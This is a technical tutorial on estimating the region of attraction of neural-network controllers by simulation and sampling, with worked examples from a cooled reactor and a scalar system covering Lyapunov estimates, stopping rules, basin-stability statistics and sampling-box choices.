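# Sampling-based estimation of regions of attraction for learned controllers

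## What a region of attraction is and why it matters for a learned controller

A region of attraction is the set of starting states from which a controlled system returns to the operating state its controller should hold. It matters wherever a disturbance can push a process far from normal operation, because a process pushed outside the region may settle at some other operating state, cycle, or run away. A stable linear system returns from any starting state, but for most nonlinear systems the region has a boundary. When the controller is a neural network, engineers can rarely write that boundary as a formula, so they estimate it by simulating from many starting states or by testing, on sampled states, a function that should decrease along every trajectory.

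Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state is the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines its future behavior. The setpoint is the state the controller should hold. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, define a controller, or policy, as a map from the current state or measured output, and possibly a reference signal, to a control input. In a learned controller, this map is a neural network trained from data or by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions and uses the resulting rewards to improve the policy. The plant and controller together form the closed loop. Because the controller sets the plant's inputs, the starting state alone determines the trajectory, or path of states over time, when there are no disturbances.

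### A cooled reactor with two states

Bo, Yin and Liu (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control*, worked with a continuously stirred tank reactor. Reactant A flows into a well-mixed tank as fast as the mixture flows out. Inside, A turns irreversibly into a product and releases heat, and a cooling jacket carries heat away. The state has two components: the concentration of A, written c_A, in moles per litre, and the temperature T in kelvin. The controller sets one input, the coolant temperature T_c, which must stay between 285 and 315 K. The model is

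dc_A/dt = (q/V)(c_Af − c_A) − k(T) c_A

dT/dt = (q/V)(T_f − T) + (−ΔH/ρc_p) k(T) c_A + (UA/Vρc_p)(T_c − T)

where k(T) = k₀ exp(−E/RT) is the rate at which A reacts.

In the first equation, the flow q through the volume V pulls the concentration towards that of the feed, c_Af, while the reaction uses A up. In the second, the same flow pulls the temperature towards the feed temperature T_f. The middle term is the heat of reaction, ΔH, spread over the heat capacity ρc_p of the mixture, and the last is heat passing through the jacket wall at a rate that UA sets. With Bo and colleagues' parameter values, and time in minutes, the equations become

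dc_A/dt = (1 − c_A) − k(T) c_A

dT/dt = (350 − T) + 209.2 k(T) c_A + 2.092 (T_c − T)

k(T) = 7.2 × 10¹⁰ exp(−8750/T)

The exponential term causes the difficulty. At 350 K the rate k is 1 per minute, and a rise of five degrees increases it by 42 per cent, so a hotter tank reacts faster and heats itself further. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor*, Torraca Neto, Capron and colleagues (2025) controlled a reactor with the same equations and attributed its potential instability and several steady states to this term.

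The setpoint is c_A = 0.5 mol/L and T = 350 K, with the coolant at 300 K. There the reaction heats the mixture by 104.6 K per minute and the jacket cools it at the same rate. Neither concentration nor temperature changes, so this state is an equilibrium. With the coolant fixed at 300 K, the reactor has two other equilibria, one near 324 K where little of the feed reacts and one near 370 K where most of it does. Linearising the equations around each equilibrium shows that nearby states converge only to the one near 324 K. Small deviations from the setpoint double about every 15 seconds, so the controller has to keep adjusting the coolant temperature to hold the reactor there.

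### Stability and the region of attraction

An equilibrium is stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay close, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. Engineers can usually check this locally by linearising the closed loop at the setpoint and computing the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. If all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, the setpoint is asymptotically stable. As Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) point out in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, this test doesn't show how far the stability extends. That extent is the region of attraction, the set of all starting states x₀ whose trajectories x(t) tend to the setpoint as t goes to infinity.

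Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes, gives an example small enough to solve by eye:

dx/dt = −x + x³

The right-hand side is zero at x = 0, x = 1 and x = −1, so a trajectory that starts at one of these points stays there. Between 0 and 1 it is negative, so x falls towards 0, and between −1 and 0 it is positive, so x rises towards 0. When |x| > 1, the cubic term dominates and x diverges. Starting from 1.1, x reaches infinity in less than one unit of time. The region of attraction of the setpoint x = 0 is therefore the open interval from −1 to 1.

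### Why a few tests describe a linear loop and no other

Plant engineers often judge a controller by step tests, in which they shift the setpoint or the load by a fixed amount and record how the loop settles. This works for a linear loop, dx/dt = Ax, because doubling the starting deviation doubles the whole trajectory, and the response to a sum of two deviations is the sum of the two responses. In a loop with two states, two recorded responses therefore predict all the others, provided their starting states do not lie on one line through the setpoint. If both responses decay to zero, the loop returns to the setpoint from every starting state.

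The scalar example is a counterexample to this inference. Near zero it behaves like dx/dt = −x, which returns to zero from any starting point. A test that pushes x to 0.1 finds an initial rate of return only 1 per cent below the linear prediction, and the recording shows no sign of an edge at 1. A tester would find the edge only by choosing to make larger pushes.

In the reactor, one source of such edges is saturation, which occurs when an actuator reaches its limit. At 355 K, the coldest coolant setting can stop the temperature from rising only if c_A is at most about 0.51 mol/L. Above that concentration, the temperature climbs whatever the controller commands, and a loop that looked linear in small tests no longer has working feedback. Even a linear plant has this problem if it is unstable without control. Stoorvogel, Saberi and Shi (2004), in *Properties of recoverable region and semi-global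 stabilization in recoverable region*, recall that no controller with a bounded input can stabilise a linear plant with an exponentially growing mode from every starting state. Multiple steady states have a similar effect, because the reactor may settle at another equilibrium if the controller's output sticks at a constant value.

A learned policy adds its own irregularities. Training adjusts the network on the states it visits, and ordinary reinforcement learning does not ensure sensible outputs elsewhere. In their survey of method families, Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic closed-loop guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of the plant. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) measured how irregular the resulting loops can be by training policies with three algorithms on seven simulated tasks, displacing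 the state by 10⁻⁴, and estimating whether the original and displaced trajectories converged or diverged. SAC and TD3 gave converging trajectories on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. On the walking and running models, all three algorithms gave chaotic loops, in which nearly identical starts end up far apart. Dreamer V3 produced mild chaos even on the pole-balancing task. Its trajectories kept circling in a zone of high reward without settling, so a policy can score well even when no trajectories converge to the setpoint.

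Walking has no setpoint, so results from the harder tasks are of limited use to a process engineer. Later work on a pendulum on a cart is more relevant. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), learned policies stabilised between about 20 and 57 per cent of 80,979 sampled starts, depending on the policy and the model.

The shape of the region matters as well as its size. Tedrake notes that regions of attraction are open and connected for systems with continuous dynamics. But a connected region can still bend, so with two or more state variables, the straight line between two initial states that succeed may pass through one that fails.

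### Three sets that are easy to confuse

"The states from which the system recovers" can mean three different things. These meanings differ in the scalar example if we treat it as a closed loop with the plant dx/dt = x³ + u, the controller u = −x, and an actuator that can deliver any u between −8 and 8.

The region of attraction depends on the controller. For this one it is still the interval from −1 to 1, but the rule u = −x − x³, clipped at the actuator's limits, recovers every start between −2 and 2. No controller can recover a start at 2 or beyond, because there the plant's own drift, x³, matches or exceeds the strongest opposing input. The null controllable region, or recoverable region, is the set of states from which some permitted input leads back to the origin. Comparing it with a controller's region of attraction shows how much of the available control effort that controller uses.

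In *Enhanced Stability Regions for Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Process Systems*, Mahmood and Mhaskar tested two predictive controllers, which choose each input by optimising over a model of the plant, on a reactor with limits on heat input and feed concentration. From the same starting state, one controller stabilised the reactor and the other failed to. A failed simulation is therefore evidence about the controller, and only an argument about all permitted inputs can show that the state was unrecoverable.

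The third set, the constraint-respecting region, is the part of the region of attraction whose trajectories stay within the plant's limits all the way back. If the scalar plant's state must never exceed 0.5 in magnitude, this region runs only from −0.5 to 0.5. A trajectory that starts at 0.7 returns to zero but already violates the limit at the start. In one dimension a trajectory moves straight toward zero, but with two states it can start within the limits, leave them and still converge, so checking the starting state is not enough.

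Authors do not always distinguish between these terms. *Provably-Stable Neural Network-Based Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) defines the region of attraction as the set of initial states whose trajectories remain inside the operating region, so its definition already includes the limits. Stoorvogel and colleagues also include the constraints in their definition of the recoverable region, and they call the set that one controller achieves a "constrained domain of attraction".

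The reactor's best-known boundary combines the second idea with the third. Bo and colleagues require the temperature to stay between 345 and 355 K, and they computed the largest set of states from which some sequence of permitted coolant temperatures keeps the reactor within its limits indefinitely. That set spans the whole temperature band but only part of the concentration range, because the reaction releases too little heat when the concentration is low. At 345 K, with the coolant at its warmest, the reaction makes up for the heat lost through the jacket only if c_A is at least about 0.40 mol/L. With less reactant, the temperature falls below 345 K.

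Bo and colleagues' calculation supports the claim that a reactor starting outside the set will break its limits, but not their stronger claim that it will eventually diverge. A reactor that has cooled to 324 K is far outside its limits, but with the coolant at 315 K the cool equilibrium no longer exists and the tank warms up again. This doesn't establish whether a controller could then stop it at 350 K. Being inside the set means that some controller can keep the reactor within limits, which Torraca Neto and colleagues rightly distinguish from converging to an operating point. It doesn't guarantee that any particular policy will succeed, and all the policies Bo and colleagues trained failed from some starting states inside the set.

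### Lyapunov functions and inner estimates

Simulation follows one trajectory at a time, but a method Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892 lets us draw conclusions about all of them at once. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state, much as energy does in mechanics. It is zero at the setpoint, positive around it, and decreasing along every trajectory in some region. Checking the decrease requires no simulation, because the chain rule gives the rate of change as the gradient of V multiplied by the right-hand side of the closed-loop equation.

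For the scalar example, Tedrake uses V = x²/2. Its rate of change is x(−x + x³) = −x² + x⁴, which is negative for all nonzero x between −1 and 1. The sublevel set of V for a chosen value c, which contains all states where V ≤ c, is the interval from −√(2c) to √(2c).

Suppose that the sublevel set where V is at most c is bounded, and that V decreases everywhere in it except at the setpoint. A trajectory that starts inside cannot leave, because V would have to rise as it crossed the boundary, and V is falling there. The sublevel set is therefore invariant. The trajectory also converges to the setpoint. If V levelled off at some value m above zero, the trajectory would stay forever among states where V lies between m and c. That set is closed and bounded, so the rate of decrease has a minimum on it that is greater than zero, and V would drop below m in finite time. V must therefore go to zero,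 and the state goes to the setpoint.

Every state in such a set returns to the equilibrium, so the set lies inside the region of attraction. Engineers call a region meant to have this property an inner estimate. To find the largest inner estimate for a given V, Bechihi and Kapnopoulos raise c until the decrease condition is about to fail. With V = x²/2, that happens at c = 1/2, and the sets with smaller c together fill the interval from −1 to 1.

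An estimate rarely matches the true region this exactly. *Estimating the Region of Attraction*, a tutorial from the open-source scientific computing project SciML, trains a neural network to serve as V for the same equation and obtains the interval from −0.788 to 0.821, about 80 per cent of the true region. The estimate errs on the safe side, leaving out a start at 0.9 even though it returns. A different V would give a different interval.

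The argument needs a complete sublevel set on which V decreases, because a trajectory can leave the region where V can be lowered even while V is falling. This happened in the reactor example of Mahmood and Mhaskar. Their failing controller started at a state where a permitted input could lower V, and it chose such inputs at every step. But the starting state lay outside the largest sublevel set on which such an input existed at every state, and after 0.12 minutes the trajectory had moved to states where no permitted input could lower V any further. The successful controller also lowered V, but it kept the trajectory among states where V could still be lowered.

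*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a neural controller that holds an iron ball at a set height, and estimates its region of attraction as a sublevel set of V inside the zone where V decreases. That zone is larger than any such sublevel set. The paper presents this as a sign that the true region is larger than the guaranteed one. The true region may well be larger, but a decrease in V at a state outside the sublevel set does not show that the ball returns to the set height from there.

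## Deciding from a finite simulation whether a state returns to setpoint

Whether a state belongs to the region of attraction depends on how its trajectory behaves as time goes to infinity. A finite simulation therefore can't establish with certainty that a solution converges, as Cunis (2023) notes in *Probabilistic Region-of-Attraction Estimation with Scenario Optimization and Converse Theorems*. In the scalar example dx/dt = −x + x³, a trajectory that starts at 0.5 approaches zero but never reaches it. Schultz, Hellmann and colleagues (2017), in *Bounding the first exit from the basin*, count a trajectory as returned if it crosses a chosen surface around the equilibrium within a chosen time. Every label depends on a stopping rule like this, and a poor rule can both exclude states that converge and include states that don't.

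### The labelling procedure

The engineer first chooses a horizon T, a tolerance (the distance from the setpoint that counts as close enough) and limits on the state beyond which the run stops. The tolerance needs a value for each state variable. In the reactor, a tolerance of 0.1 on everything would be strict for a temperature in kelvin and loose for a concentration whose setpoint is 0.5 mol/L. The steps for each starting state are then:

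1. Set the plant to the starting state, and set any memory in the controller to a stated initial value.
2. Simulate the closed loop step by step.
3. If the state crosses a limit, stop and label the start "failed".
4. If the state comes within the tolerance and stays there for a set time, stop and label the start "returned".
5. If the horizon ends first, label the start "undecided".

Counting undecided runs as failures does no harm to an inner estimate, but it biases a measurement of the region's size downwards.

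Labeling a run "failed" requires as much evidence as labeling it "returned". A run that crosses a plant limit shows only that its initial state is outside the constraint-respecting region. To show that the initial state is outside the region of attraction, the run must reach a state from which it cannot return to the setpoint, such as one that converges to another equilibrium.

### Horizon and tolerance errors

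The scalar example has an exact solution, so we can check the labels. The time a trajectory takes to fall from x₀ to a tolerance r is

t = ½ ln[ x₀²(1 − r²) / (r²(1 − x₀²)) ]

The state takes about 1.7 time units to reach 0.1 from 0.5, 5.4 from 0.999 and 8.9 from 0.999999. Each tenfold step closer to the edge at 1 adds another 1.15 units, so no finite horizon is long enough for every state that returns. With a horizon of 5, a tester who counts unfinished runs as failures misclassifies every start between 0.998 and 1.

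The table gives the largest start that reaches the tolerance within the horizon. The true edge is 1.

| Horizon | Tolerance 0.01 | Tolerance 0.1 | Tolerance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.264 | 0.843 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.896 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.829 | 0.998 | 0.9999 |

Trajectories that start just inside and just outside the region of attraction also stay close together for a long time. At t = 5, the trajectory from 0.999999 has reached 0.98 and the one from 1.000001 has reached 1.02. Only the first will return to the setpoint, but at this point "undecided" is the right label for both.

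Some simulations stop when the state stops moving, which is risky near the edge of the region of attraction. At 0.999999 the scalar state moves at 0.000002 per unit of time, so a rule that treats any speed below 0.00001 as a steady state would end the run immediately. A steady-state rule should therefore also record where the run stopped.

To choose a horizon, an engineer can plot the fraction of starts that have returned by time T. Schultz and colleagues call this probability the finite-time basin stability, and expect it to approach the true probability of return as T grows. A plateau suggests that most of the runs that will return have already done so, but it can't rule out a few slow ones, or runs that come close to the setpoint and later leave.

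### Runs that settle in the wrong place

A loose tolerance can produce false inclusions. A state that circles the setpoint forever at a distance of 0.05 passes a tolerance of 0.1 at every instant, as does one that settles at a second equilibrium 0.05 away. A state that drifts slowly can also pass if the run ends before the drift becomes visible.

Suppose the reactor's controller sets the coolant to T_c = 301 − 2(T − 350), which is one kelvin too warm at the setpoint. The closed loop then has a steady offset, with a stable equilibrium at about 350.6 K. A test with a 1 K tolerance labels nearby starts as returned, but a test with a 0.5 K tolerance never labels a settled run that way. Strictly, the setpoint has no region of attraction here, because it isn't an equilibrium of the closed loop. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) includes the requirement that the point be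 an equilibrium in its account of stability for deterministic systems.

A learned controller can settle near the setpoint instead of at it, because the network only approximates the right action there. Tailor and Izzo (2019), in *Learning the optimal state-feedback via supervised imitation learning*, trained networks to copy optimal flights of a simulated quadcopter. The quadcopter reached the target with a small error and then settled at a nearby hovering point. For ten of the networks, that point lay between 0.0023 and 0.1058 m from the target. One network trained on time-optimal flights had an offset of 0.0302 m, so it would pass a tolerance of 0.1 m and fail one of 0.01 m. Tighter tolerances also took longer to meet. With this network, trajectories took an average of 1.987 seconds to come within 0.1 of the network's own equilibrium in every state variable, and 13.370 seconds to come within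 0.00001.

Larger failures can also appear late. In *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (2021), Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang trained networks to stabilise a 64-state model of an unstable fluid-like equation. One controller followed the optimal, stable trajectory closely until about t = 15, then became unstable. A simulation that stopped at t = 10 would have shown only good tracking.

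*Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022), by Nakamura-Zimmerer and the same two colleagues, describes a clearer case of settling in the wrong place. Under one controller, a simulated fixed-wing drone followed the optimal path, suddenly lost stability, and eventually settled at an unwanted steady state. Closed-loop equilibria under ordinary networks were often far from the target, which in flight means a lasting error in altitude, course or attitude. In tests from 100 random starts, most of these networks failed to stabilise the target, including networks that had learned the optimal actions accurately. Accuracy on held-out samples of the control action is therefore weak evidence that the state will return to setpoint.

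The 2021 paper assumes that the optimal controller stabilises the setpoint exponentially and that the network's action is never far from the optimal one. It proves that trajectories starting close enough to the setpoint end up within a distance of it proportional to the largest action error, but it doesn't prove that they converge to it. *Learning Neural Feedback Linearization for Data-driven Systems via Augmented Lagrangian* (2026) reaches a similar result for controllers that use a learned model to cancel the plant's nonlinearity. The tracking error stays bounded, and the disturbance that causes it vanishes only if the network represents the plant exactly.

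Before labelling any states, an engineer can check for the fault directly. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues use a root-finding algorithm to locate the closed-loop equilibrium near the target, then check the eigenvalues of the linearised loop there. They also make the target an equilibrium by subtracting the network's output at the target from its output everywhere. Their 2022 designs also match the gain of a stabilising linear controller at the target, which guarantees local stability even if the network is poorly trained. On the drone, however, these designs still had some trouble with distant starting states.

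### Stopping at a terminal set

A more reliable rule replaces the tolerance with a terminal set, a small set of states around the setpoint that the engineer has already shown will return to it. A run can then stop as soon as it enters the set, and its label no longer depends on what counts as "close enough". In the scalar example, V = x²/2 proves return from every state with |x| ≤ 0.5. A run from 0.999 enters this interval after 3.7 time units, while reaching 0.1 takes 5.4.

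This rule also excludes the false inclusions above. If V decreases everywhere in the set except at the setpoint, the set can't contain a limit cycle or a second equilibrium. If the setpoint isn't an equilibrium, no such V exists, and the engineer has to build the set around the loop's actual equilibrium and report the offset.

With several states, the linearised loop dx/dt = Jx supplies a candidate. Choose a symmetric, negative definite matrix Q, such as minus the identity, and solve

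JᵀL + LJ = Q

for L. If all the eigenvalues of J have negative real parts, W = xᵀLx is a Lyapunov function for the linearised loop, and its sublevel sets are ellipsoids. Schultz and colleagues show that the largest of these inside a ball of radius ρ is the one with xᵀLx ≤ λρ², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of L. The engineer still has to make the ellipsoid small enough for W to decrease along the full nonlinear loop as well. The calculation also needs a controller with a derivative at the setpoint, which smooth activation functions provide.

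A plain ball around the setpoint may not work as a test for convergence, because a trajectory can enter it and leave again. In the stable linear loop dx/dt = −x + 10y, dy/dt = −y, a state starting at x = 0, y = 1 moves from a distance of 1 from the setpoint to about 3.7 before it returns. The state still converges because the loop is linear, but in a nonlinear loop such an excursion could carry it out of the region of attraction.

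### The truncated-sum test

Cunis uses a finite-time test from Balint, Kaslik and colleagues (2006), *Methods for Determination and Approximation of the Domain of Attraction*. It applies to loops that advance in discrete steps, with the setpoint at zero. Simulate p steps from x₀ and add up the squared distances:

V_p(x₀) = ‖x₀‖² + ‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_p‖²

The test then compares the sum V_p with c_p = (p + 1)r², where r is the radius of a ball from which every state is known to return. It labels the start "returned" if V_p is below c_p and "undecided" otherwise.

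The test never wrongly accepts a state in exact arithmetic. If all p + 1 states along the run were at least r from the setpoint, each term of the sum would be at least r², and the sum would be at least (p + 1)r². A smaller sum therefore means that at least one state lay inside the safe ball, and the trajectory converges from there. Balint and colleagues also prove that every starting state that returns to the setpoint passes the test for some p, because its sum levels off while (p + 1)r² keeps growing by r² per step.

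The proof depends on r. Balint and colleagues look for a number of steps m and a ball such that a trajectory starting from any nonzero state in the ball is closer to zero than it started at every step from m to 2m − 1. Longer runs split into blocks of these lengths, so the trajectory is inside the ball from step m onwards, even if it leaves briefly before that. Cunis computes a lower bound on the radius from powers of the loop's linear part and a bound on the nonlinear remainder.

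Cunis's first example is an unstable linear plant with two states and a linear controller whose output saturates at −1 and 1. Here m is 5, the safe radius is r = 1.5052, and p is 25, which gives a limit of about 58.9. The test is conservative for a start at (2, 0). The controller saturates for the first eight steps, and the state enters the safe ball at step 13, but the sum after 25 steps is about 60.6, so the test is inconclusive. With one more step, the sum is 60.8 and the limit is 61.2, so the start passes.

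If only labels are needed, stopping when the state first enters the ball is simpler. This accepts every start that the sum accepts, because a sum below the limit implies an earlier entry. But the sum gives each start a number that varies continuously with the state, and Cunis can fit a region to these numbers. With either test, the guarantee covers only the simulated map, so the simulation has to match the real loop. Rounding error can also change labels close to a fractal edge.

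### Controllers with memory

The definition of the region assumes that the starting state determines the trajectory. When the controller has memory, the plant's state alone doesn't determine it. An integrator stores the accumulated error, a filter stores past measurements, and a recurrent network carries hidden values from one step to the next. All these values are part of the closed loop's state. *MAD* (2025), on reinforcement learning with stability constraints, notes that work on policies with memory enlarges the state vector in the same way.

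A variation on the scalar example shows why this affects labels. Suppose the plant is dx/dt = x³ + u with u = −x + w, where w is a signal left over in a filter and decays as dw/dt = −w. If x starts at 0.9 and w at 0, x returns to 0. If w starts at 0.5 instead, x passes 1 after about 0.3 time units and never returns. A table that lists only x would therefore give x = 0.9 two contradictory labels.

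Integral action is a common way to remove steady offset, so this problem is hard to avoid. *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control* (2022) feeds the accumulated error to a neural policy for this reason, since the integrator stops changing only when the error is zero. With an integrator, the reactor would have three states, and a simulation that always starts the integrator at zero would map only one slice of a three-dimensional region. After a real disturbance, the integrator holds the error accumulated over the preceding minutes.

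Cunis's second example has the same structure and the same plant, but uses a predictive controller whose optimiser runs for 25 iterations per step. Its last answer, a sequence of three inputs, is reused as the next starting guess. Those stored inputs count as states, so the loop has five in total. The safe radius falls to 0.6132, and Cunis uses 250 steps instead of the 25 used for the simpler controller. The published region is for an initial guess of zero and could differ for another guess.

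A recurrent controller's hidden state can also keep changing by itself. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) found that the hidden states of trained policies settled into repeating loops, and that they recovered after a disturbance to either the hidden state or the physical one. The tasks restarted the physical system at intervals, which helped create the loops, so the finding may not apply to a controller that holds a setpoint. The hidden state is still worth recording during labelling, because it may still be changing when the plant looks steady.

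### Control interval, integration step and random actions

A digital controller measures the plant, chooses an action and holds it until the next measurement, so the length of this control interval, h, is part of the closed loop. With dx/dt = x³ + u and u = −x held for h time units, a small deviation changes by a factor of about 1 − h per interval. The deviation dies out if h is less than 2, and alternates in sign and grows if h is greater than 2. Labels computed for one control interval therefore can't be reused for another.

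Discretizing time can also change the region's shape. Balint and colleagues give a one-dimensional map whose region of attraction is two separate intervals, from −2.79 to −2.46 and from −1 to 1. A state in the left interval jumps over the gap in a single step, which a continuous trajectory can't do.

The simulator's integration step should be shorter than the control interval, with the action held constant between control updates. A step that is too long produces behaviour that the plant doesn't have. Euler's method moves the state along its current rate of change for one step. With a step of 2.5, it sends almost every start between −1 and 1 in the scalar example into a cycle between 0.447 and −0.447, although the true system returns from all of them. Backward Euler, which uses the rate of change at the end of the step, can make a diverging state appear to return. Applied to the unstable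 equation dx/dt = x with a step of 3, it halves the deviation at every step. These steps are far too long for a system that changes over one time unit, but a step of a few milliseconds is just as long for a plant with millisecond dynamics. A simple check is to halve the step and label again, treating any start whose label changes as undecided.

Reinforcement learning often trains a policy that draws its action at random from a distribution, and engineers may then deploy only the mean action, which produces a different closed loop. Suppose the deviation shrinks by 10 per cent per step and the random part of the action adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The state then never converges but fluctuates around the setpoint with a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the noise is Gaussian, the state lies outside a tolerance of 0.1 about 38 per cent of the time. With the mean action, the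 state converges. Near the edge of the region, a randomised policy may return the plant to the setpoint in one run and fail in the next from the same start, so the result for each start should be a frequency over repeated runs instead of a single label.

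## Sampling starting states to measure the region and trace its edge

With a stopping rule, an engineer can label any starting state by simulating it, but must choose which states to simulate. Drawing states at random from a box lets the engineer estimate the fraction of states in the box that return to the setpoint. Choosing states near the edge of the region locates that edge with fewer simulations, but the error formulas for random draws do not apply to states chosen this way.

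### Counting the starts that return

Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, proposed measuring stability by the fraction of random starting states that return. They called this basin stability, after "basin of attraction", another name for the region of attraction. Linearisation can miss changes in this fraction. In their simple model of the Amazon rainforest, a drying climate shrinks the range of losses from which the forest can recover but doesn't change how quickly it recovers from small ones.

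Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, set out the procedure in four steps:

1. Draw N independent starting states from a chosen distribution, usually a uniform one over a box.
2. Simulate each one until it is clear whether and where it converges.
3. Count the number M that return to the desired state.
4. Report M/N.

The error of this estimate follows from the independence of the draws. Let p be the true fraction of the box that returns, and give each run the value 1 if it returns and 0 if it does not. Each value has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent values add up, so M has variance Np(1 − p), and dividing M by N divides the variance by N². The standard error of the fraction is therefore

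√( p(1 − p) / N )

The standard error is largest when p is one half. Menck and colleagues point out that with 500 runs it stays below 0.023. Halving it takes four times as many runs. If the 80,979 pendulum starts mentioned earlier were independent draws, their standard error would be below 0.2 percentage points.

The sample size in the formula is the number of independent runs, which can be smaller than the number of labels. In *Multistability in the Duffing-Holmes oscillator*, Marti and Leonel (2026) used 4,096 starting states per setting to measure the regions of attraction for a particle shaken in a double well. Because the system is symmetric, they built the sample from mirror-image pairs and simulated only one state from each pair. They report a standard error below 1.1 percentage points, about what 2,048 independent runs would give.

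Undecided runs add uncertainty that the standard error doesn't include. At one transition in the same study, more than a third of the starts were still undecided when the simulation ended. In such cases, an engineer can report a range, counting the undecided runs as failures for the lower end and as returns for the upper end.

Counting the runs that return also works for a policy that draws its actions at random. Each run then needs a new starting state and independent noise, and the fraction that return estimates the probability of return averaged over the box. Lindner and Hellmann (2018) similarly extend basin stability to noisy systems in *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions*, with no more sampling than a deterministic system needs.

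### Exact intervals and the case of no failures

A common 95 per cent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works well for fractions near one half but badly for those near 0 or 1, and a good controller's fraction is usually near 1. If every run returns, M/N is 1, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point.

The exact binomial interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids this by using the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing no more failures than the test found is 2.5 per cent. Its lower limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing at least that many is 2.5 per cent. Over repeated tests, such intervals contain the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time. For 10 failures in 200 runs, the exact interval runs from 2.4 to 9.0 per cent, while the approximate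 one runs from 2.0 to 8.0 per cent and so understates the highest plausible failure rate.

When no run fails, only an upper limit is of interest, and it has a simple form. If the true failure rate is f, the chance that all N runs return is (1 − f)ᴺ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. A thousand runs without a failure therefore leave an upper bound of 0.3 per cent. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean test would happen less than one time in twenty. A bound of one in 10,000 needs 30,000 clean runs, and a bound of one in a million needs three million.

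These intervals assume that the engineer fixed the policy, the box and N before looking at the results. An engineer who finds a failure, retrains the policy and tests again needs new random starts and has to report the full number of runs in the new test.

### What the fraction says about location

The standard error doesn't depend on the number of state variables, because each start either returns or fails, like a toss of a biased coin. Zhang and Strogatz (2021) illustrate the benefit in *Basins with Tentacles* with a ring of 83 coupled oscillators. The ring can settle into many different states, which differ in how many full twists the oscillators' phases make around it. A grid with ten points per axis would need 10⁸³ starts. With a million random starts, the estimates for states with up to six twists had converged, including one that attracts only about 0.03 per cent of starts. But ten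 million starts reached none of the stable states with more than eight twists.

Sampling can miss a small pocket of failing states in the same way. Suppose a box extends from −1 to 1 along each axis, and every state in it returns except those in a ball of radius 0.05. In two dimensions, the ball fills π × 0.05² / 4 of the box, or about 0.2 per cent. In six dimensions, it fills about one part in a billion.

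| State variables | Share of the box that fails | Chance that 1,000 runs all miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 14% | 1,500 |
| 3 | 0.0065% | 94% | 46,000 |
| 4 | 0.00019% | 99.8% | 1.6 million |
| 6 | 0.00000013% | 99.9999% | 2.4 billion |

In all four cases, 1,000 runs without a failure give the same correct bound of 0.3 per cent. This bound limits the total volume of failing states but doesn't show whether they lie in a far corner or next to the setpoint, where small disturbances would often push the system into them.

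Treating the pocket as a ball is a simplification. In a deterministic loop, any state whose trajectory later enters the pocket also fails, so a real pocket usually extends back along the trajectories that lead into it. This makes a sample more likely to hit the pocket, by an amount that depends on the plant.

### Choosing the box

The fraction of starts that return means little unless the sampling box is also given. In the scalar example dx/dt = −x + x³, the region of attraction runs from −1 to 1. With the same controller, all starts return if the box runs from −0.9 to 0.9, 80 per cent return if it runs from −1.25 to 1.25, 50 per cent if it runs from −2 to 2, and 10 per cent if it runs from −10 to 10.

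The size of the sampling box affects the fraction more in higher dimensions. If a six-dimensional box already contains the whole region, doubling the box's width along each axis divides the fraction by 64. Even with the smallest box that contains it, a ball fills 79 per cent of the box in two dimensions and only 8 per cent in six. Fractions are therefore hard to compare between plants with different numbers of states.

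Menck and colleagues tried boxes of different sizes for their oscillator networks and found no qualitative difference in the results. They were comparing the stability of networks, and a ranking can stay the same when the box changes. The fraction reported for a single controller, however, depends on the box. Schultz and colleagues instead chose a sampling distribution that reflects how likely each disturbance is, so that the fraction is the probability of recovery from a realistic disturbance. In the reactor, the concentration has natural limits at zero and at the feed's 1 mol/L, but the engineer has to choose the temperature range based on knowledge of what can go wrong.

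The box also has to cover the controller's memory, such as the error stored in an integrator. Marti and Leonel warn that areas on a slice of the state space may not match volumes in the full space.

A slice can still be the right choice if disturbances affect only a few variables. Nitzbon, Schultz and colleagues (2016), in *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability*, disturbed simulated power grids at one node at a time, with 200 runs per node. They measured basin stability and also survivability, which is the fraction of runs that stay within frequency limits. A run can pass either test and fail the other, so a count for the constraint-respecting region should include only runs that pass both. By combining the two measures, they also discovered previously unknown end states in which solitary oscillators fall out of synchrony and turn at a frequency other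 than their natural one. Recording where each failed run ends up takes almost no extra computation and can reveal an unwanted operating state.

### Fractal and riddled regions

Some regions have edges so intricate that a tiny simulation error can change the labels of many starts. If the error in the state has size ε, starts within ε of the edge have uncertain labels. For a smooth edge, their share of the box is proportional to ε. For a fractal edge, which shows new detail at every magnification, the share is proportional to ε^α, with α below 1. If α is 0.25, halving the share requires reducing the error by a factor of 16.

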